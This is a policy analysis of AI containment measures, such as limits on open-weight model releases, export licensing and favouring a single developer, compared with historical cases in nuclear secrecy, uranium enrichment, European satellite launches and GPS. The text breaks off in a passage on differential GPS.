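# Unintended effects of restricting open-weight AI models or favouring a single AI developer

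## What is being restricted, and what could go wrong

Under a containment policy for artificial intelligence (AI), a government tries to keep a dangerous capability from spreading by limiting who may build, release, hold or use the models that have it. Some of these policies restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others let one trusted developer stay ahead, so that it alone holds the most capable systems. Supporters cite the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Critics answer that states and firms denied access will buy elsewhere, build their own or band together, and that those who keep access gain power over those who don't have it. Governments faced this problem earlier with atomic energy, satellites, encryption and armed drones, and the United States faced it again with AI in 2026.

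### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, describes how developers produce these numbers in a 2025 regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A developer first designs an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, but at this stage the outputs are mostly meaningless. The developer then trains the model by feeding it large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs improve. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can work them out. The weights are much harder to reproduce because training the most advanced models takes huge clusters of specialised chips, but anyone who obtains a copy of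 the weights can skip the training.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. The omission matters little for containment, since users can run or fine-tune the model without either. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new examples so that it behaves differently.

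A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the copies or control how they behave. Deleting the original file does not affect copies on other people's disks. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file can remove it through further training, with "minimal cost and effort" according to Özcan and colleagues. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

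A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. Analysts at CSET, a centre for research on technology and security at Georgetown University, stress that the original developer then decides who gets access and whether anyone may alter the model. In practice, a provider can log, screen and limit requests, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. This control is imperfect, because users also get past hosted models' safeguards with carefully worded prompts, thieves may copy the weights, and competitors can train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Still, a hosted provider can act quickly when it finds a serious problem, whereas a developer that has published its weights can only release a safer version and hope that people switch to it.

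### Four policies that debate runs together

A ban on release forbids domestic developers to publish weights but lets them sell hosted access, so most ordinary customers would notice little. The argument for the ban is that a developer can always publish later but cannot undo publishing too early. Özcan and colleagues add that nobody systematically tests for dangerous abilities beforehand, so it may become clear that a model crossed a threshold only after people have downloaded and misused it. There is also a military argument. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, as CSET points out, so a state that cannot buy advanced chips can adapt a published American model instead. The American government had considered these arguments by July 2024, when the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, advised it to collect evidence on open-weight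 models and compare the risks with set thresholds before changing its approach.

A ban on foreign models stops a government's own citizens and companies from using weights that are already public. It does nothing to stop a criminal abroad from using the same weights. Dependence is a better argument for such a ban than spying, since a model on the user's own machine need not send anything back to its maker. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with the telecom equipment that Huawei spread around the world. The strategy is to give the weights away, sell products around them, and own the resulting dependency. The models are good enough for this to work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model was within one generation of the American frontier by independent measures. Once hospitals and software firms have built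 on such a model, moving them off it is slow and expensive, which is a reason to act early. Americans argued over a ban of this kind in 2026.

Licensing foreign access to hosted models goes further than guarding the weights, because it covers the models' answers, which reach users abroad even when the weights do not. An article in Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, calls these answers a distinct national security problem that remains however tightly a company holds its weights. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, can probably write technical material that American law already forbids anyone to send abroad without a licence, and can do so on demand for anonymous users. An article in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, argues that if the safeguards failed on a model with strong offensive cyber skills, a hostile user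 would gain real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. It would be odd for a government to require a licence to export an attack tool but not to give foreign users a service that writes one. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its power to license foreign access against two models from the American company Anthropic, and Khawam (2026) starts from this episode in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

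Finally, a government can give one developer a protected lead through exclusive contracts, privileged access to chips or limits on its competitors. The argument for this is that a company a year ahead of its rivals can stop to test a worrying model without losing its lead, while a company two weeks ahead cannot. Having one developer also means fewer copies of the most dangerous weights and fewer buildings to guard. The Bureau of Industry and Security made part of this argument for the United States as a whole. It held that American security requires American leadership in AI, and that sharing the technology in stages gives people time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the strongest weights spread.

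There is a large gap between the case for a leading country and the case for a leading company, though. Several American laboratories can race each other even when their country is well ahead, so a national lead does not by itself give any of them room to pause. A defender of the single developer must also argue that the favoured company would use its lead to improve safety, and that outsiders could check whether it did.

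### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule included the first American export control on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), it covered closed weights, those a developer has not published, if training had taken 10^26 or more computational operations. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, except for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, provided the destination was not under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers produced with American chip technology.

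Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even those above the threshold. Each time someone published the weights of a stronger model, the closed models weaker than it would no longer be controlled. Export lawyers call the underlying idea foreign availability, meaning that comparable products are available from suppliers the controlling state does not govern. Here, though, an American release would have counted just as much.

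The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights, but not the weights of a model that anybody could download. The Bureau of Industry and Security was chiefly worried about theft and diversion, since a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere at once, and it treated the exemption for published weights as its general practice. The rule adopted none of the four policies, because it controlled where closed weights could be held but did not restrict publishing weights, and it placed no new restriction on foreign customers using hosted models through apps and programming interfaces.

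The rule mainly restricted chips. Eighteen allies could buy them almost freely. For countries under an American arms embargo, including China, there was a presumption that export licences would be denied. Every other country had a quota, though approved data centres could obtain more. Even the companies with the broadest approval had to keep three quarters of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

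None of this was ever enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials to ignore the rule. GAO, the office that audits the executive for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect, although people usually date its end to 13 May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it, taking effect on 19 November 2026. That regulation dropped the control on weights and tightened the one on hardware, requiring new licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing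 power to Chinese companies.

The rule was never enforced, so it cannot show what controls on weights do, but it does offer a hint about how people react to them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that industry and American partners and allies protested before any licence was required. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2025 that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". This was a new administration's forecast about its predecessor's policy, and nobody had measured any such damage.

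### The possible side effects

The simplest reaction to a restriction is to switch to a substitute, another product or route that is good enough for the same purpose, even if it is well short of the best. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models carried under 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, in late 2024. By 2026 they had roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models. Users can therefore move quickly and in large numbers, but these figures don't show whether American restrictions caused the move. The Chinese models are also far cheaper, and people on OpenRouter had already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

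Excluded states may build their own models, even inferior ones, because a government that fears losing access will pay for independence. Capable open models already come from DeepSeek in China, TII in the United Arab Emirates and Mistral in France, though CSET says it is unclear how much American open releases helped such countries. That uncertainty matters for a release ban, which would deprive foreign laboratories of models to build on but also give their governments a reason to fund them.

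States or firms may also form a counter-coalition, pooling money, technology or political effort to reduce the leader's advantage or their own dependence on it. Hedging is milder and probably much more common. A hedging customer keeps buying from the leader but also pays for an alternative in case the supply stops. It still depends on the leader and may never use the alternative. Counting every national AI programme as a counter-coalition would make the worst outcome, an actual coalition, look routine.

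A government that cuts foreigners off from a hosted AI service may push some of them to downloaded models, which lack the service's logs and filters. A hosted provider can see what its users ask for, but nobody sees what a person runs on private hardware. CSET lists private use and private fine-tuning among the obstacles to oversight of open models. The harm depends on who switches, and losing sight of one competent weapon-maker might matter far more than losing sight of a thousand translators.

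The last worry is concentration of power, a lasting rise in the share of economic, political or military control that a few actors hold. If only a handful of companies are allowed to have the strongest models, everyone else must accept their prices and conditions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter on the chipmaker Nvidia's website, argues that open weights create competition and so keep the gains from AI "broadly shared". Nvidia has an interest in this, since more companies running their own models means more buyers for its chips. CSET sees the same benefit but notes that many organisations lack the data and computing power to do much with the weights they download, so open release may spread power less than download counts suggest.

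### Telling effects from coincidences

It is easy to find a rival programme that followed a restriction. To learn whether the restriction caused it, and whether the policy was still worth having, one has to ask five things of each case:

1. What exactly did the government restrict, and for whom?
2. Who had a substitute at the time, and how good was it?
3. What changed afterwards in purchases, budgets, alliances or the place where the work was done?
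4. Would that have changed anyway? A programme that began before the restriction, or a country that kept its access and built a rival regardless, suggests that it would.
5. What did the restriction gain, in delay, in harm avoided or in bargaining power?

American controls on AI chips show why the fourth question matters. Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because three years of tightening opened no durable gap between American and Chinese AI, and the existing gap narrowed. That compares the situation before and after the controls, but measuring their effect requires a comparison with what would have happened if Chinese laboratories had bought every chip they wanted, which nobody has observed. If a rival would have matched some capability in two years without controls but took four years with them, the controls delayed it by two years, even though most people would still say they failed.

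Another article in Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can buy time and still impose real costs in chipmaking equipment, but can no longer settle who leads in AI. A government could accept both claims and keep its controls. It would then need to say how it would use that time, for instance by repairing vulnerable software before attackers obtain the tools to exploit it, and how much lost business and friction with allies it would accept.

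The evidence from past export controls is also biased, because failures are easier to see than successes. People notice a foreign rocket or a rival model and write histories of it. A laboratory that gave up because it had no supplier, or a criminal group that never obtained a tool, leaves much less of a record. The best-known export controls are therefore likely to be the ones that somebody got around, and counting famous cases will overstate how often controls fail. Advocates of open release can make the same kind of mistake. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of any widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, as of mid-2025, is not evidence that such models are safe. For past controls, the best protection against this bias is to search for less obvious signs of success, such as cancelled orders, postponed programmes and buyers who settled for something weaker.

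## American atomic secrecy after 1946 and the states that built their own programmes

The United States ended the Second World War as the only country with atomic bombs, and until the 1970s was also the only large exporter of enriched fuel for nuclear power stations. It used both positions to influence who else could have the technology. Britain built its own bomb anyway, the Soviet Union stole much of the information it needed, and Western Europe built its own fuel plants. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s. That small number is some of the best evidence for containment, even though the British, Soviet and European programmes are among its critics' best examples.

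### How Britain lost its partner

Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, rather than the tons others had assumed. When American officials offered a joint project in August 1941, the British did not reply. A year later the American effort was far larger than Britain's, and the minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the two projects. British scientists joined the American laboratories, and in exchange Britain let the United States limit British commercial use of atomic energy after the war. A second document, signed in September 1944, extended the cooperation into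 peacetime.

That paper had little effect. Roosevelt died in April 1945, his signature did not bind his successor, and American officials could not find their copy, which someone had apparently misfiled as a document about naval guns. In November 1945 Truman agreed to full and effective cooperation with Britain and Canada, but by April 1946 he was telling the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, that this did not oblige him to help Britain build an atomic plant. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act classed information about atomic weapons and the material inside them as "restricted data", which officials could not share with any foreign country, including allies. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

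On 8 January 1947, a week after the act took effect, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. The act doesn't fully explain their decision, because the government had already taken steps towards a bomb in 1945 and 1946. Attlee set up a secret committee on atomic weapons on 10 August 1945, four days after the bombing of Hiroshima. In December that committee approved a reactor and processing plant to make enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year. The Cabinet's defence committee accepted military advice to acquire atomic bombs on 22 July 1946, ten days before Truman signed the act. The December decision is the strongest evidence that Britain wasn't just reacting to the loss of American cooperation, because Truman had recently promised Attlee that cooperation would continue.

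The ministers also had important reasons besides the McMahon Act. Attlee later wrote that NATO did not yet exist and that the Americans might have gone home again, as they had after the First World War. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946, just after an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs." Margaret Gowing, the project's official historian, thought the decision came from an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon. The McMahon Act also shut out Canada, another partner in the wartime work, but Canada never built a bomb.

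So exclusion did not create the British wish for a bomb, but it almost certainly delayed the bomb and made it more expensive. Britain had to repeat work that its own scientists had helped with in America, while its factories were stopping for lack of coal. The first British test took place off Australia on 3 October 1952. The United States tested a hydrogen device a month later, which left Britain behind again, and in 1956 Britain still had only fourteen atomic bombs.

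Exclusion explains more of what came next. The British government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, again mainly for status and deterrence, but also in the hope of persuading the United States to reopen the partnership. Britain tested a working design in November 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapons designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and their nuclear partnership is still the closest either country has. The change in the law also gave other allies an incentive to develop their own weapons, including France, which was close to its first test.

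### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

In June 1946, while Congress was still working on the McMahon Act, the American government offered to give up its atomic monopoly under certain conditions. The Baruch Plan, named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, would transfer control of atomic energy from national governments to an international authority. The authority would run the dangerous activities itself, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

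The Soviet Union objected above all to the order of these steps. It would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and stop its own work at the start, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage and decided, in practice, when that stage had been reached. Even after disarmament, American engineers would have known how to build a bomb, which Soviet engineers did not. Without a veto, Moscow would also have faced a Security Council in which it was usually outvoted. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and working out controls afterwards. The Americans could hardly accept this, since they would have given up their bombs with no means of checking that Stalin wasn't building any. The Soviet Union declined to support the plan in December 1946.

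Better terms would probably not have changed much. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The plan did not cause the Soviet bomb, though it may have wasted a small chance of stopping it.

Soviet spies had partly defeated American atomic secrecy before Congress wrote it into law. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British mission, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. A month earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Historians usually estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because its engineers still had to find uranium, run a reactor and extract the plutonium.

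Legislators had good reason to conclude that each additional partner made leaks more likely. Canadian investigators had exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Montreal laboratory, as a Soviet spy, and his arrest in early 1946 hardened opinion while Congress was debating the McMahon Act. Fuchs's leak had also come through the alliance. The Act came too late to stop him, and the allies it shut out were not building a bomb to use against the United States.

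### Reactor fuel and the European rivals

American influence over civilian nuclear power depended on enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. GAO explained in an early 1975 report to Congress that most power reactors need 2 to 3 percent, weapons need more than 90, and an enrichment plant can produce either. The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units. A large 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 units a year, and enough highly enriched uranium for a simple bomb takes roughly 5,000. A plant that can fuel one such reactor could therefore supply around twenty bombs a year if its owner rearranged it.

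Washington therefore wanted foreign utilities to buy American fuel rather than build plants to make their own. Each buyer had to accept inspections and promise not to make weapons. The US State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, written in late 1974, described these sales as valuable partly because a country that needed regular refuelling had a reason to keep its promises.

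In 1974 the United States stopped taking long-term orders for uranium enrichment. In May 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's three enrichment plants, had begun requiring customers to sign eight years before the first delivery, rather than about one, and to commit for at least ten years. Customers rushed to sign before a deadline of 30 June 1974, and by then contracts and requests covered reactors totalling 364,000 megawatts, while the plants could supply 320,000 at most. The Commission had already suspended signing on 9 June. In August it offered firm contracts for 48 of the outstanding requests and conditional ones for the other 45, and said that it would take no more. During the suspension it still signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel, so other customers could see that politics affected their place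 in the queue.

All of this happened because the plants were full, not because of a containment policy. According to a Commission statement in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, officials had predicted a year earlier that they would reach their legal limit on contracts in 1974. The administration could have built another plant but wanted private companies to do it, which would save the government $7–9 billion through 1985. By early 1975 no company had made a firm commitment.

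Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970, and France and its partners set up Eurodif in 1973. Nuclear Engineering International's *Is trade action fair on U?* (2002) attributes the creation of these two European competitors to rising American prices and the closed order book, but the order book did not close until June 1974 and so cannot have been the cause. In March 1974 the Commission's Brussels office was already reporting that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because the two consortia were firming up their plans.

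Dependence on a single supplier is a better explanation. *International contracts on uranium enrichment* (1973), a conference paper from the French atomic energy commission, complained that the sole supplier dictated both the price and the conditions, and concluded that its customers should develop an alternative, although nobody had yet refused them anything. Western European customers still asked for 33 American contracts by the June deadline, because the oil crisis had speeded up their reactor programmes and they were no longer sure that the new European plants would be ready in time.

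The American halt in contracting probably pushed foreign enrichment programmes further. The State Department's study warned that the "contracting gap" was leading foreign customers to look elsewhere and expand their own programmes. In July 1974, a British minister told Parliament that the European Community had passed a resolution on enriching uranium within its own borders (Hansard, 1974). GAO wrote only that the halt "may have further encouraged" foreign suppliers, and the dates support that caution. A White House memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library recommended new capacity so that customers would again see the United States as a reliable supplier.

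In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection if they wanted American fuel. The Act was a response to India, which had exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India refused the inspections. Jayita Sarkar notes in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of research on American non-proliferation policy, that President Carter used waivers to keep India's fuel coming. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, so the United States lost a customer and India still had not accepted the inspections. However, the government also made its ordinary fuel contracts more attractive in 1978, as officials told the NRC, the body that regulates American reactors. Customers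 now had to commit for only five years at a time, so the effect of the export law on sales is hard to separate from the effect of the better terms.

The American share of the enrichment market collapsed, though slowly. In 1974 the United States was the only country exporting enrichment on a large scale. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, a 1986 law-journal article, described the American monopoly outside the communist world as having ended only recently. By 2000 the American company USEC, which had taken over the government plants, met 70 percent of American demand, and about two fifths of that was uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. European companies supplied the other 30 percent. By December 2013 one of them, Urenco, had 31 percent of the world market, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, while the United States had given up its own enrichment. The plant still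 running on American soil, in New Mexico, belonged to Urenco.

Ordinary business failure explains most of this decline. American planners had prepared for hundreds of reactors that nobody built. Their plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Urenco's centrifuges needed a small fraction of the electricity. In 1985 the government closed its oldest plant and dropped its own centrifuge project in favour of a laser method. USEC abandoned the laser method in 1999, after the government had spent nearly $2 billion on it. A more generous export policy would not have made the old plants competitive.

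The European plants also created another place from which enrichment technology could be stolen, a risk whenever customers respond to a monopoly by building a second source. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make bomb material. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

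The United States also lost bargaining power, as GAO had feared in 1975. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, report that the United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China together supplied nineteen. In 2014 American negotiators wanted Vietnam to give up enrichment in a binding agreement, but they had to settle for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia were offering reactors with fewer conditions.

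### Evidence that the controls worked

In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today, although many more countries could build a bomb if they chose to. Nearly a dozen countries started bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had started one since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies this decline.

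Miller attributes much of it to American threats. Laws that Congress passed from 1976 onwards required the government to cut off economic and military aid to countries that pursued sensitive nuclear technology. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that a government that depends on American aid and protection will expect the sanctions and never start a programme. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions fall on the countries least likely to give in. In his data, sanctions stopped a programme already under way in only three of 22 cases, but that count leaves out the governments that never started. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, compares this to speeding fines, since a count of fines misses the drivers who slowed down because they expected one.

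If the argument is right, dependence on the United States should have held countries back more strongly after the threat became credible in the late 1970s than before. Miller tested this with worldwide statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that dependent countries were less likely to pursue a bomb once the laws were in place. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory well, since both relied on American protection, had started their programmes before the laws made the threat credible, and stopped under pressure. In his dissertation, Miller (2014) goes further and concludes that deterrence accounts for most of the worldwide decline in bomb programmes.

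That last claim is harder to establish, because so much else changed in the same decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power, took effect in 1970. Miller's result holds when he accounts for which countries had ratified it, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed the behaviour of all countries, including those outside it, and it is hard to distinguish statistically between a change in 1970 and one in 1976. Sarkar objects that the United States often ignored weapons programmes when that suited its interests, most obviously in Pakistan, whose help it needed against the Soviet army in Afghanistan after 1979. There is good evidence that a credible threat restrained countries that depended on the United States, but it is much less certain how many bombs it prevented.

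Controls on supply had mixed results. After the Indian test, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common conditions for sales. The roundtable's reviewers doubt that it achieved much before the 1990s, since companies and their governments were eager to sell and much of the equipment had innocent uses. Under American pressure, France cancelled sales of plutonium extraction plants to South Korea in 1976 and to Pakistan in 1978. South Korea did not get a bomb, but Pakistan already had Khan's centrifuge designs and switched to uranium.

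Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks research on American policy leaves out the Soviet Union. He argues that if Washington had let its allies have the bomb, Moscow would have helped its own allies get one, and both would have lost influence over them, so the two superpowers worked together to stop other countries from getting it. If he is right, the success of nuclear controls depended on the leading country's main rival wanting them too, and is weak evidence of what a leader can achieve alone.

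American policy also gave countries something in return for not building nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues list defence commitments and civilian nuclear trade among its tools, alongside sanctions, threats of war and sabotage. Some strategists now expect sabotage between AI rivals as well. West Germany and South Korea gave up the bomb while hosting American troops. Miller (2019) likewise argues that sanctions will remain useful only if governments that comply get prompt and meaningful relief. Britain was offered no such bargain in 1946. It lost access to the information and had no guarantee of protection until NATO provided one three years later.

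### Why nuclear technology was controllable

The hard part of building an atomic bomb is making the uranium-235 or plutonium, without which a design is useless. More than 80 percent of the money for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, went to the two sites that produced these materials, and only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a workable design in under three years. Secrecy about design could therefore delay a determined country only a little.

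The material for a nuclear weapon is difficult to produce. Uranium-235 and ordinary uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by just over 1 percent, so a plant has to repeat a tiny separation many times. Plutonium requires a reactor and then a heavily shielded plant to extract it from radioactive fuel. These facilities take years to build and need equipment that few companies sell. Inspectors can weigh what goes in and what comes out, and stray particles can reveal secret work. Above all, enriched uranium cannot be copied, so a country that sells some has less of it, and a thief has to carry it away.

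An AI model's weights are easy to copy, which makes them more like the bomb design. AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium is the advanced chip. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) that five companies make the vast majority of the equipment for producing such chips. This gives governments something physical to control before a model exists, but they have much less control once its weights are public.

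Even physical control of nuclear material became harder as the technology improved. A gaseous diffusion plant was among the largest buildings in the world and used as much power as a city, but centrifuges fit into an ordinary industrial hall. Iran had been building a largely underground enrichment plant at Natanz for some time before an opposition group revealed it in 2002.

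## Satellite launches and GPS: depending on one provider

A country that relies on foreign rockets has to ask again for each satellite launch. It also can't stockpile a navigation signal, as it could a few years' supply of enriched uranium, in case the provider changes its mind. In the 1960s and 1970s, Western Europe depended on American rockets to put communications satellites into orbit. By the 1990s, much of the world relied on the American Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States attached conditions to the launches but never cut its allies off from GPS. Europe still paid for its own rockets and navigation system, and China built a navigation system too.

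### Symphonie and the American rocket

In August 1964 the United States and its partners set up Intelsat, a consortium to run a single worldwide network of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the American company that managed the network, began with 61 percent of the vote and the European members together had 30 percent, so Comsat could block any proposal. By the early 1970s Americans supplied about half of Intelsat's capital, but American companies received 92 percent of its spending.

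Washington had two reasons to protect this arrangement. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, and a government-subsidized regional network could take away its traffic. A rocket that can launch a satellite can, with some changes, carry a nuclear warhead, and France was building a nuclear force outside American control. In September 1965 President Johnson ordered officials not to give help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems. Any country that wanted American satellite or rocket technology had to promise in writing to use it within Intelsat's rules.

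France and West Germany merged their satellite projects in June 1967 to create Symphonie, a pair of satellites that would each relay two television channels or several hundred telephone calls. They called it an experiment, but the CIA reported in *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) that within months its sponsors were admitting unofficially that they saw it as the first stage of a working system. The Americans therefore had reason to suspect that it was more than an experiment. When the partners asked NASA, the American space agency, for two launches, it offered in October 1968 to provide them for a fee if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. Any later working system would have to follow Intelsat's rules.

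Symphonie's managers took this as a refusal to launch a commercial successor. They chose Europa II instead, a rocket that several European countries were developing together. It could lift only about 400 pounds to the right orbit, so the engineers cut the satellite's transmitting antennas from three to two. The partners also failed to buy several subsystems from American manufacturers in 1970, and splitting the work equally between French and German companies caused more delay. By then, according to the CIA, the project's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

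The United States kept changing its terms. In October 1970 Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it. The Europeans took this to mean that two thirds would have to object, so they needed the support of only a little over a third. In February 1971 Johnson reversed the rule, so that two thirds had to approve. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change. Intelsat's new charter, which its members agreed that year, allowed regional systems that did Intelsat no significant economic harm. The charter made Intelsat's findings on these systems advisory, but the United States said it would treat the vote as binding.

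A declassified memorandum in the US National Archives records a concern that if the United States launched a Canadian satellite independent of Intelsat, there would be "no way to deny" the Europeans "launch assistance". The Europeans were right to suspect that American officials were looking for grounds to refuse them.

### What the conditions had to do with Ariane

European ministers approved the Ariane rocket in July 1973, eleven months before the United States and Symphonie's owners signed a launch agreement in June 1974. These dates don't quite fit the popular account that Europe built Ariane because the United States would launch the Symphonie satellites only for non-commercial use. Europa II had failed in flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973, three months before the ministers approved Ariane. American rockets launched the Symphonie satellites in December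 1974 and August 1975, for experimental and humanitarian use only, as Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts.

So the conditions could have caused Ariane, but the signed contract and the launches could not have. The Europeans had known about the conditions since 1968 and had watched them change. In October 1972, President Nixon publicly offered launches for peaceful satellites that were consistent with international agreements. This did not reassure the Europeans, who took it to mean that Intelsat still had a veto.

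André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions. This is plausible because the vote was close and the American conditions gave France a good argument for a European rocket. Only France and Belgium had supported one throughout. Britain thought American rockets were cheaper, and West Germany lost interest after the 1971 failure. The July 1973 agreement, which the European Space Agency (ESA) describes as a package deal, gave the Germans Spacelab, a laboratory to fly inside the American Space Shuttle, and the British a maritime communications satellite.

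However, Europeans had begun negotiating over a joint rocket in 1960, before the 1965 order, partly because Britain wanted a civilian use for a missile it was already developing. France also wanted industrial strength and independence from Washington in general. American conditions probably determined whether the reluctant governments would pay for another rocket after the first had failed, but they did not create the wish for one.

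In December 1971 the members of Europe's space research organisation were already willing to pay up to 25 percent more for a European rocket than for a foreign one. If the United States refused a launch, they would pay the full cost of production and development as well.

Ariane first flew in December 1979, and by the mid-1990s it had most of the world's commercial launches. American mistakes helped it a great deal. The US government had planned to move satellites onto the Space Shuttle and wind down its older rockets. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, President Reagan ended commercial shuttle launches, which left satellite owners with few alternatives to Ariane. Even Intelsat used Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane launches. Arianespace launched an Intelsat satellite in June 2001 and had orders to launch several more.

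The United States did benefit from its conditions. Symphonie never carried commercial traffic, and Europe's first operational communications satellite did not fly until 1983, on an Ariane. Intelsat therefore had no European competitor in the 1970s, though this was partly because of Symphonie's own delays.

### Blurring the civilian GPS signal

GPS satellites broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver calculates its own position by comparing when signals from at least four satellites arrive. The US government's *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS* compares the satellites to lighthouses because the signals go only one way. The operator cannot tell who is receiving them, so it cannot cut off an individual user the way the provider of a hosted AI model can by closing an account.

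The American military therefore made the civilian signal worse for everyone and kept a better, encrypted one for itself, a policy called Selective Availability. The satellites added deliberate errors that made a civilian receiver's calculated position wander unpredictably, up to about 100 metres from the true one and occasionally further, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). That was accurate enough for navigating a ship across an ocean but much less useful for aiming a weapon at a building.

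Users soon found a way round the added error. A receiver at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers, a method called differential GPS. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting errors that another part of the government had added.

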